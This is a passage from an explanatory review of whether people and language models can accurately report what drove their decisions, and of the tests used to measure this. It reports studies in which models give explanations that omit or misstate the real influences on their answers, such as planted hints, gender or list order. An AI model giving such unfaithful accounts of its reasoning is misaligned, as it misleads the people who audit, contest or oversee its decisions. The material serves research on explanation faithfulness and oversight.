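Part of the answer is that earlier researchers assumed that everyone chooses by adding up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did so. Suppose a renter always takes the larger home, whether the difference is 50 square feet or 1,000. A formula that treats the second difference as 20 times as important will fit her choices badly and may misstate how much each attribute matters to her. Her report that only size mattered would look mistaken although it was true. Morris and colleagues fitted six possible methods of choosing to each person's choices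 and relied most on the ones that fitted best. Earlier studies also tended to use small groups of students and did not attach real consequences to the choices.

The choice of task explains more of the difference from Nisbett and Wilson. The people choosing homes saw nine named attributes in each of 100 choices, and the researchers asked about those same nine. They did not ask whether it mattered which home was on the left, the kind of influence that the shoppers missed. Morris and colleagues point out that real choices rarely come in tables, and that people may have less insight into less explicit influences. They also warn that people may be unwilling to recognise or admit social biases. Together, the studies suggest that people can often report how they weighed the things they deliberately considered, but are poor at detecting influences that they did not consider or would not think plausible.

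### A less flattering measurement

*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) tested self-knowledge with fewer choices. Its "knowledge of weights" method asks people to choose 14 times among three options, each described by six attributes, and then to divide 100% among the attributes according to how much each influenced their choices. The average correlation between the weights people reported and those inferred from their choices was about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs. People rated their confidence in their reports at around 80 out of 100.

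*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024), by the same pair, found similar results for a politically important decision, the choice of a school. Supporters of school choice in America argue that parents know best what their children need from a school. Average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Parents of high-school-age children did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents. If participants had chosen by the weights they reported, they would have picked a different school in 16% to 21% of cases.

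These correlations measure something different from the 0.80 and 0.86 for homes, which are much higher. Morris and colleagues compared the attributes within each person, which shows whether someone knows that price mattered more to her than size. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, which shows whether those who say they care more about price than other people do really put more weight on it. Suppose everyone puts price first and knows it, but nobody knows whether they care about it more than their neighbours do. The within-person correlation could then be close to 1 and the between-person correlation close to 0. The within-person correlation is more relevant to a ranked list of reasons for one person's decision.

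Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who knew their weights perfectly and always followed them, and even these simulated people had correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65. Real people's correlations, at about 0.5, were significantly lower in just one of the four domains. The shortfall was clearer in how often reported and revealed weights led to different choices, which was 14% to 17% of cases for real people but only 6% to 7% for simulated ones. In the school studies, the ceiling was higher, at nearly 0.8, and real people fell well short of it.

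Asking people to make a hundred choices can distort the results in the other direction. Cash and Oppenheimer argue that long, repetitive tasks push people towards simple strategies, such as relying on one attribute. These strategies are probably easier to report, so the high figures for homes may overstate how well people understand their everyday decisions.

### Should machines have to do better than people?

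Hinton's remark is too sweeping as a description of all human reasons. People choosing a home from a table of attributes did not make up a story to explain their choice. Hiring is a harder case because an interviewer reacts to a candidate's voice, looks and manner as well as qualifications, and has motives for not noticing some of those reactions. The job-applicant experiment, in which people misjudged what had made them like a candidate, supports Hinton's remark when applied to hiring, to the extent that it withstands the criticisms of it.

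John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) drew on evidence of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They worry that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and so hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. When a loan officer says she refused an application because she doubted the applicant could repay, we accept this explanation in terms of beliefs and goals, and do not ask what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of automated decisions should be of the same general kind, and that some proposals for regulation demand more than is necessary or helpful.

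Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* for a double standard: algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. They apply the argument to areas such as automated transport.

The psychological evidence gives some support to holding AI explanations to a stricter standard, even though it shows that people are often wrong about themselves. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, observers who had never seen the file could predict what would affect ratings of intelligence, because they shared a culture with the raters. A shared culture lets us fill gaps in one another's explanations and notice when a reason is odd. It is a much less reliable guide to an image classifier that relies on patterns people cannot see.

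Scale also matters, because if a bank uses one model for every application, the same hidden factor affects everyone. Loan officers have different blind spots, so an applicant whom one of them treats unfairly may do better with another. A stricter standard also takes less work to apply to a machine. Dhami had to include seven repeated cases and hope that busy magistrates would not recognise them, while a bank can run its model on the same application a thousand times with different names. Researchers have already given language models much the same test as the people choosing homes, and a model can make more than 100 choices without boredom affecting its answers.

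## How can a language model's explanation of itself be tested?

Morris and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for choosing a home with their actual choices, and every home was described by the same nine attributes. A language model, by contrast, usually explains itself in free text, its input isn't divided into attributes, and its true reasons are spread across its parameters. Researchers therefore test for something observable that should accompany a faithful explanation. For example, they delete the words the model called important and see whether its answer changes, or check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

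### Deleting the words that supposedly mattered

If certain words decided a model's answer, the model should not be able to give that answer without them. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) built a test on this idea that needs only ordinary access to a chatbot. They ask the model whether a film review is positive or negative, and ask it to list the words whose removal would make it impossible to tell. They then black out the listed words, such as "great" and "amazing", and show the model the edited review in a new session, where it may also answer "neutral" or "unknown". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still relies mainly on checks of this kind.

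In another version, the model edits the input to reverse its own answer. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, rejected a biology graduate for a senior software engineering job. When the researchers asked it to change at most five words so that the answer would be yes, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They then submitted the edited résumé in a new session, so that their request for a yes could not influence the answer, and the model accepted it.

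A model can pass this test without identifying the actual reason for its decision. Llama 2 may have rejected the original candidate for lack of experience, and a computer science degree may have made up for it. A model that imitated human recruiters well in both steps would also pass, even if it had no information about its own workings. Madsen and colleagues would count its explanation as faithful because it matches the model's behaviour. In the deletion version, a model could pass by listing every word in the review, since the test doesn't limit how many words it can list.

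Failures are also hard to interpret, because a differently worded request might have produced a better explanation. Madsen and colleagues try several wordings for this reason. Their method can't check an explanation that cites a general principle instead of words in the input.

### Inserting a word that changes the answer

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues add words instead. If an added word changes the model's answer, they check whether the new explanation mentions it. In one example, a model reads about a musician in a black suit and has to say whether the text supports or contradicts the description "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral", since the text does not give the man's height. When the description becomes "A tall person in a blue suit", the model sensibly switches to "contradiction", but its explanation,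 "A man is not a tall person", does not mention the added word "blue".

This test starts from a factor known to have changed the answer, but how it did so is unknown. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that a new word might shift the model's focus to other parts of the input. They assume this is rare, and that the explanation should mention the word anyway.

The test also doesn't check the reasons for the original answer. To check those, Atanasova and colleagues build a new input from the stated reasons alone and see whether the model gives the same answer. One model answered "neutral" and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it only the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first, contradicting its own explanation. They could build such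 an input for fewer than half of the cases in this example's dataset, because the parts they extracted from an explanation had to be full sentences.

A model can get a perfect score on the insertion test by repeating its entire input as the explanation. That explanation would mention every inserted word without showing which words affected the model's decision.

### Comparing effects with mentions

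To close this loophole, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, check whether explanations mention influential words more often than words that make no difference. Their correlational counterfactual test inserts many words, one at a time, and records two numbers for each. E is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. I is the word's effect on the answer:

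I = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

P(y) and Q(y) are the model's probabilities for answer y before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation between I and E over all the insertions. Its maximum is 1, and it is 0 if mentions carry no information about effects.

In one example, a model read about four horses pulling a carriage and had to judge whether the horses were scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" changed its probabilities by 0.7, and its explanation was that the horses were joyous and therefore not scrawny. When an explanation mentions a word that had a large effect, as this one did, the correlation rises. Using probabilities also avoids a problem with the insertion test, which counts a word that moves an answer from 49% to 51% but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

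Many commercial systems do not reveal their probabilities, so Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tried a simpler score in which I is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not. Across 75 models, this score accounted for 92% of the variation in the original.

The same study examined how the length of explanations affects the scores. Suppose an experimenter inserts 100 words, and 10 of them change the answer:

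| Explanations | Mention, of the 10 words that mattered | Mention, of the 90 that did not | Insertion test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0.44 |
| Long | 9 | 36 | 90% | 0.30 |
| Copy of the whole input | 10 | 90 | 100% | none |

Copying the input no longer helps, but the correlation is now higher for short explanations, even though the long ones mention nearly every word that mattered. Influential words are rare, so mentioning irrelevant ones lowers the correlation considerably. If 50 of the 100 words had changed the answer, and each style had still mentioned influential and irrelevant words at the same rates, the long explanations would have scored 0.52 and the short ones 0.50. Which style looks more faithful can therefore depend on which words the experimenter inserts. Random insertions seldom matter much. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed the answer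 of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B model.

Siegel and colleagues propose a score that avoids this problem. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and for each length they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of irrelevant words mentioned. The score is the area under the curve through these points, which is 0.5 for a model that mentions words at random and 1 for a perfect one. The short and long explanations in the table would together score 0.825.

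The test has other weaknesses. The program that looks for mentions misses synonyms, and it gives credit for a sentence saying that the word is irrelevant. The test also handles redundant reasons badly. If a text already contains one sufficient reason for an answer, inserting another changes nothing, so an explanation that cites the new reason loses points.

Some words also affect a model's answer in ways that no sensible explanation would mention. Given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, Qwen 2.5 72B answered with near certainty that the text did not settle whether the man was outdoors. When the building was described as "greyish", the model answered with 94% confidence that he was outdoors, and its explanation cited the sweeping. By the test's standard, the explanation should have mentioned the building's colour.

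Siegel and colleagues raise the more general worry that a model's explanation of its answer to an easy question can match its decision without the model reporting anything about itself. If there is one natural way to answer a question, a competent model probably uses it, and a model trained to sound reasonable will describe it. A model's high scores on common-sense questions are therefore weak evidence that its explanations are accurate when the real reason is embarrassing.

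### Changing whole concepts

People usually explain decisions with concepts such as age or experience, not single words. Matton and colleagues therefore measure two quantities for each concept in a question:

- **Causal effect:** the average of D(answers after changing the concept ‖ original answers) over the concept's alternative values. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same.
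- **Explanation-implied effect:** the share of the model's explanations, for the original question and the changed ones, which imply that the concept influenced the answer.

Faithfulness for a question is the correlation between the causal effects and the explanation-implied effects of its concepts. In the nursing example, swapping the candidates' genders raised the first candidate's share of the answers from 26% to 70%, a causal effect of about 0.42 under the formula. The explanation-implied effect of gender is zero. If gender had a larger causal effect than age and traits, which most explanations cited, the correlation would be negative.

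A second language model lists the concepts in each question, suggests other values for them, rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed, and judges which concepts each explanation treats as influential. Most questions contain only a few concepts, and running a language model repeatedly is expensive, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools results from the whole dataset. They assume that related concepts have effects of similar size in different questions.

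This method shows which concepts an explanation hides or exaggerates, so a user might learn to avoid using a particular model to compare men and women. But the second model can make mistakes at any step. The method also requires concepts that can be changed separately, and many can't be. Mayne and colleagues report that the method produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records.

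Another limitation is that the causal effect measures how much a concept changes the answer but not in which direction. An explanation that cites a candidate's age as a point in her favour therefore gets full credit even if her age counted against her.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues don't look for mentions at all. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In their test, a second model, the predictor, sees one patient's record, the first model's diagnosis and the record of a similar patient. It predicts the diagnosis for the similar patient twice, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is

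NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the accuracy gained divided by the most that could have been gained. If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, so the score is one third. If accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, the score is minus one third, which means the explanations misled the predictor.

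If the similar cases differ too much from the original, the predictor needs to know things the explanation could not be expected to cover. For example, suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and explains that the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, the predictor would also need to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. Using real records also rules out patients who could not exist and allows factors to change together. Their main experiments used 7,000 pairs of cases and averaged the results of five predictors.

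In this test, an explanation can gain credit for stating a rule or describing how two factors combine, and it loses credit for getting the direction of an effect wrong. The test does not require a program to determine what counts as a mention.

But the score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. A stronger predictor might benefit more from the same explanation, or might do so well without it that there is little room to improve. In the second case, small gains and losses cause large swings in the score. Madsen and colleagues also point out that it is hard to make observers rely on an explanation instead of their own knowledge of the world. Subtracting the accuracy without the explanation solves only part of this problem, because the explanation could still help by reminding the predictor of general medical knowledge, which any competent model could have done.

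### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

The results can depend on how researchers judge whether an explanation has acknowledged a factor. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which models had changed their answers to match a planted hint, and judged each case in three ways. A program that searched for set phrases found that the models acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language models to catch what the program missed raised this to 82.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model had treated the hint as a reason, the figure was 69.7%.

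For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the panel method found that models acknowledged the hint in 97% of cases, while Claude found acknowledgements in 54%. Much of this gap comes from explanations that mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. For example, a model may note that a professor suggested B and then argue for B on other grounds. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Young concludes that researchers should report a range of figures from several methods and should not compare numbers from studies that judged acknowledgement differently.

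Different tests can also disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness scores, one based on Madsen and colleagues' method, to select the most faithful explanations from a set. The scores often disagreed substantially, so the choice of score affected which explanations were selected. This is not surprising, because even when a word is necessary for an answer, an honest explanation may need to mention other things.

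In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) examined whether such tests work. They altered what models treat as true, so that they would know the right explanation in advance. For example, one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good test should score the explanation that cites Berlin higher for the first version and the one that cites London higher for the second. The seven tests they checked, including word insertion and a form of simulatability, all often did no better than chance.

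This result is serious, but it counts more against some tests than others. For the simulatability measure, an observer predicted the answer to the original question. Both explanations lead to "no", so this measure was unlikely to distinguish them. Mayne and colleagues instead ask about other cases. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava also changed the models' beliefs through the prompt rather than by altering their parameters, and wrote the explanations themselves. The measures might do better on explanations that models produce naturally.

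In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency, not faithfulness to the model's inner workings, because they compare some of the model's outputs with others. Their method uses SHAP to compare the parts of the input that influence the answer with the parts that influence the explanation. This gets closer to the model's computation, but it has SHAP's problems and assumes that the two patterns of influence should match.

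How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. A refused applicant mostly wants to know what would have changed the decision, and for that the explanation only needs to be consistent with the model's behaviour. A safety researcher looking for a hidden motive needs more, because a model could match its explanation in every case the researcher tests and behave differently in others.

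### Unstable answers and fading cues

All of these tests compare answers, so they are less reliable when a model answers inconsistently. If a model gives a different diagnosis when a researcher repeats the same question, then the edit may not be the cause of a changed answer. Researchers can turn off the random choice of words, as Young and Siegel and colleagues do, or run each question many times, as Matton and colleagues do. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, because of inconsistency, even an observer who knew the most likely answer to every question would score only 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The explanations scored far below these limits, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

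Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that such requests affect how accurately models answer. If the model explains first, its answer builds on the explanation and may differ from the one it would have given otherwise. The request can alter the answer even when the model answers first, because the model has already read the request. So if a bank asks for reasons only when it audits its system, the decisions it audits might differ from the ones its customers received.

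Tests that plant a misleading cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", are also limited because they are informative only when the model follows the cue. A model that ignores the cue may still give unfaithful reasons for its ordinary decisions, but the test can't detect them. In a post about their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore such cues reliably and that Anthropic stopped using the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that model's system card, Anthropic said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Some models still follow the cues. The open-weight models in Young's early 2026 study did so in about a third of the runs.

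### Judging explanations by their use

In a July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. They propose also judging whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps someone make a better-informed decision or take an effective step. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to a doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records, and if the evidence is correct, it is useful regardless of why the model produced it.

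This works because the doctor is judging the case, not the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to use self-explanations to audit and contest automated decisions, which requires knowing why the system decided as it did. They consider it unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation, so they describe actionability as a complement to faithfulness. Explanations used in audits and appeals therefore still need to be measured for faithfulness.

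## How accurately do language models report what drove their decisions?

Researchers can instill preferences in a model and then ask the model about them, which is useful because nobody can look up its true preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

### Planted preferences

Plunkett and colleagues invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in each choice differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for flats. For each character, a computer drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on 50 choices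 by each character. These examples showed which option the character chose but never the weights.

The models then made 50 new choices on behalf of each character, and the researchers calculated revealed weights from them. These correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. **The reported weights correlated with the revealed weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.**

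The weights had to be random because a model can often describe its reasons correctly by guessing. Most buyers like high ceilings, so a model that says a high ceiling counted in a flat's favour will usually be right, even if it has no information about its own decision. With random weights, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also couldn't work out the weights from their own choices, because the sessions where they reported the weights included no choices.

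Common sense could still have helped the fine-tuned models describe their choices if the training had left some of their ordinary preferences in place. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, whose answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models' reports must therefore have contained information about how they chose.

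The models' reports did not necessarily contain enough information to rank the attributes. Since the weights could be negative, a report earned credit for correctly indicating whether an attribute counted for or against an option. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a report with the right direction for every weight but no information about size would score 0.87. With the right direction for only 81% of the weights, and still no information about size, it could score 0.54. However, 50 choices give only an estimate of the revealed weights, so even perfect reports would have scored below 1.

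The fine-tuned models were slightly less accurate about preferences that nobody had planted. When they chose for 100 new characters and had to imagine their tastes, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40, even though common sense could have helped them here. (Training on examples of accurate reports raised all these figures.)

### Naming the main reason

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) asked models for one reason instead of five weights. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. A table rated each option low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The models answered with the letter of the option they chose and one attribute, such as "A. Safety."

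For each model and topic, the researchers fitted a regression to the model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. The regression gives each attribute a weight and multiplies it by the difference in levels between the options. The attribute with the largest product in favour of the predicted choice is the top driver. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety 2, so safety is the top driver of this choice, although the model generally gives efficacy more weight.

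The regression predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weights all four attributes equally. The attribute that the model named matched the top driver only 61.0% of the time. Here are the averages over the three topics, with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Choices predicted, no reasoning | Choices predicted, reasoning | Top driver named, no reasoning | Top driver named, reasoning |
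|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% | 86% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% | 80% | 48% | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% | 82% | 60% | 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% | 65% | 56% | 44% |

GPT-5-nano without reasoning was the clearest example of a model that chose consistently but explained its choices badly. Reasoning helped every model except Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model and was also much harder to predict.

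The 61.0% figure probably understates how accurately the models reported their top driver. When the regression predicts the wrong option, its top driver is an attribute that supports the option the model rejected, and a model explaining its choice honestly would hardly ever name that attribute. If all of these cases were counted as mismatches, the models named the top driver in about 76% of the remaining cases. But guessing would also do quite well on this test, because the chosen option was better on three attributes at most, and when it was better on only one, any sensible answer would name that attribute and count as correct.

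Many of the mismatches occurred in near-ties. Freedman and Toni also compared the model's stated reason with the attribute that most supported the option it chose, and sorted the cases by how far that attribute was ahead of the next. The two disagreed in 42.0% of cases in the closest quarter and 11.0% in the clearest quarter. The mismatches in the clearest quarter are more serious because one attribute clearly dominated, while it matters little which of two almost equal reasons a model puts first.

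The regression could itself be wrong about what drove a choice, so the researchers collected 314 cases in which the regression and the model pointed to different attributes, then deleted one of those attributes from both options. Deleting the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the model's stated reason. The regression was therefore a better guide to the model's behaviour than the model's own explanation. Some of the changes must be noise, because two runs on the same problem, often with the attributes reordered or the options swapped, produced different choices about 27% of the time.

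The models' stated reasons were at least sensible. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the thickness of the border on its label, or with the symmetry of its packaging, the models named the irrelevant attribute in no more than 0.3% of cases. Asking for scores did not improve accuracy much. In a fresh session, the researchers had each model score how decisive each of the four attributes was, and the attribute it scored highest was the top driver 61.3% of the time.

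### How much explanations help an observer

Asking a model to name one attribute may understate what it can convey, because a free explanation can mention several factors and how they combine. Mayne and colleagues tested free explanations from 18 models by measuring how much they helped other models predict the explainer's answers about similar cases. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, which is 35% of the possible gain. Across the models, this share ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Google's Gemma 3 4B.

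The averages combine topics with very different results. Explanations produced 42.8% of the possible gain for diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For Gemma 3 12B, the figure for dilemmas was −30%, meaning the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

Inconsistent answers account for only part of the shortfall. Explanations delivered 36% of the possible gain for Qwen3-32B and 35% for Gemma 3 27B. If inconsistency were the only problem, they could have delivered 78% and 91%. When a model's answer varies from run to run, an ideal explanation would include a warning that the decision was close and might have gone the other way, but Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that included one.

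The gains should be discounted somewhat because an explanation might improve predictions simply by making the original answer seem well founded. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change far too often. When the answer had stayed the same, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often, and they gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three.

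In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the predictors would presumably have been wrong without them.

### Self-explanations against post-hoc methods

If a model's own list of factors is only moderately accurate, an auditor might prefer a list computed from outside the model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on a common database task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. For example, the model might have to decide whether a Nikon D850 listed by one shop and a Nikon D750 listed by another are the same camera. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this for ten datasets and scored the importance of each field or word.

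The researchers deleted the top 10% of each ranking, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how well the model could still match the records. They report the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area indicates a better ranking, because performance should drop sharply at the start if the most important factors are at the top of the list. The average areas were between 0.13 and 0.32 for self-explanations, and between 0.03 and 0.09 for two post-hoc methods, Lemon and CERTA. Lemon is a relative of LIME. CERTA copies values from other records until the answer flips, and counts how often each field was among those changed.

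This test slightly favours the post-hoc methods, because they find important factors by altering records and seeing how the answer changes, and the test works in much the same way. But a list that does badly on it is of little use for learning which parts of a record the model needed.

The self-explanations also depended on the prompt. The researchers used a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a prompt with ten worked examples. Switching from one to another reversed the order of roughly a third of all pairs of fields in Claude's rankings, and nearly a fifth in GPT-5's. An auditor who asked Claude twice in different words could easily get two different lists of reasons for the same decision.

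With the plain and step-by-step prompts, Claude's explanations were also much less faithful when its answer was wrong (the areas differed by almost 0.5), which is when people most need an explanation. The worked examples removed most of this gap, and neither GPT-5 nor Llama showed much of a gap. The post-hoc rankings were about equally faithful whether the answer was right or wrong.

The drawback of post-hoc methods is their cost, because they run the model again for each altered record. Teofili and colleagues propose a hybrid called Ellmer that uses self-explanations to narrow the search:

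1. Ask the model for its own ranking with each of the three prompts.
2. Keep the factors that appear most often near the top.
3. Run a post-hoc method on those factors only.

Ellmer used about a tenth as much text as the full methods, or less, which lowers the cost because language model providers charge by the amount of text. Its average areas were still within 0.03 of theirs, which suggests that the self-explanations usually included the factors that mattered, even if in the wrong order. Including them is a modest achievement for whole fields, because Ellmer's shortlist starts with half of the fields. It is more impressive for single words, because the shortlist starts with only five and the records in some datasets average hundreds of words.

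In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar compromise. The words that models picked out as their reasons largely agreed with human judgment but did not fully match how the models decided. When the researchers asked a model for a changed input that would reverse its answer, the suggestion sometimes failed, so they generated many suggestions and kept only those that worked when tested on the model. On average, this was 16 times faster than SHAP. Both studies use self-explanations as a quick source of hypotheses to check by other means, which seems about right given their accuracy.

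### Does size help?

Very small models are bad at explaining themselves. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They used a version of Madsen and colleagues' test, in which a model makes small edits to a text to reverse its own answer. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive and whether one statement followed from another. These are the shares of edits that changed the answer:

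| Task and family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Statements, Llama | 20% | 88% |
| Statements, Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points on average. That can't continue, because the largest models are already close to the maximum. On film reviews, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters did as well as the one with 70 billion.

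Some of this improvement may come from better writing rather than better self-knowledge, since a skilful edit would probably change the answer of almost any competent model. To find the smallest change that works, a model needs more specific knowledge of its own threshold, and models do poorly at this. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models usually manage to reverse their answer but change more than they need to. When required to make a minimal edit, the models typically changed too little and the answer stayed the same. A loan applicant who relied on such an explanation might be told that she needs to earn £20,000 more when £2,000 would be enough, or the reverse.

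Kalyvas and colleagues also had models list the crucial words before editing them. This made the edits more like those human annotators would have chosen and kept them closer to the original text, but it did not consistently make them more faithful. A developer who judged the explanations by how human they looked would have seen a clear improvement.

In the prediction experiments, increasing model size stopped helping early on. The gain rose from 11% to 36% as Qwen 3 models grew from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, but Gemma 3 models reached their best result at 4 billion and then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend. The gain was 33% for GPT-5 nano and 35% for GPT-5.2, and in the Claude 4.5 family the mid-sized Sonnet (34%) beat both the smaller Haiku (27%) and the larger Opus (28%). Letting models reason for longer also made little difference. Similarly, Plunkett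 and colleagues found that GPT-4o was barely more accurate than GPT-4o-mini. A model seems to need some general ability to explain itself at all, but making it larger after that does not reliably make its explanations more faithful.

### How models compare with people

The human studies also used correlations, so their numbers look comparable to those for models. The comparison should also include *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) because its task was closer to real use. Twelve models recommended one of five invented hotels, thousands of times, and gave a reason. The researchers randomly varied each hotel's guest rating, price, number of reviews and several other attributes, then compared the attributes the models named with those that actually affected their recommendations.

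| Who reported | Choices | Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Morris and colleagues) | Homes | 0.80 and 0.86 | Nine attributes within each person |
| People (Morris and colleagues) | Films | 0.57 | Attributes within each person |
| People (Cash and Oppenheimer) | Homes, jobs, colleges, partners | About 0.5 | Different people on the same attribute |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (Plunkett and colleagues) | 100 kinds, planted preferences | 0.54 and 0.50 | All 500 attributes together |
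| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (Plunkett and colleagues) | 100 kinds, no planted preferences | 0.46 and 0.40 | All 500 attributes together |
| Twelve models (Baig and colleagues) | Hotels | 0.59 to 0.85 | Order of the attributes over many choices |

The last column shows why the table should not be read as a ranking. Plunkett and colleagues pooled attributes from 100 kinds of choice, and much of the correlation they found could come just from models correctly reporting whether each attribute counted for or against an option. The hotel figures describe the models' general policies, so they do not show whether the reason given for any particular recommendation was correct.

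The tasks also differed. People choosing homes had just made 100 choices and could remember some of them, while GPT-4o had to report its weights with no choices in view. People were also describing their own tastes, while GPT-4o was describing Macbeth's. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best human result, about 0.80, is similar to their models' result after training in self-report. The models scored well below that before the training.

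On this evidence, models without special training probably report how they weighed each factor less accurately than people choosing homes from a table, and perhaps about as accurately as people choosing films. The comparison is loose, and settling it would take a study that gave people and models the same choices and questions. Even the burglars who judged whether houses were occupied mostly identified their own most important factor, and Freedman and Toni's models did roughly the same.

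Nearly all of these tests involve choices with a few visible, named attributes. Freedman and Toni's models only had to pick their reason from a list of four, or six in a harder version, yet GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B named the main driver just 64% and 56% of the time. A patient's history or a covering letter comes with no such list, and a decision about it may depend on its tone, length or paragraph order. The hotel study included one such influence, the order in which the hotels appeared. Appearing first helped a hotel as much as cutting its price by about $12 a night, but the models did not mention order in their reasons.

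## What do models' explanations of themselves leave out?

The hotel models' explanations left out list order, a cue that does not affect which hotel is better. Researchers know more about omissions of arbitrary cues like this than about any other kind because they can plant the cues themselves.

### Cues that changed the answer

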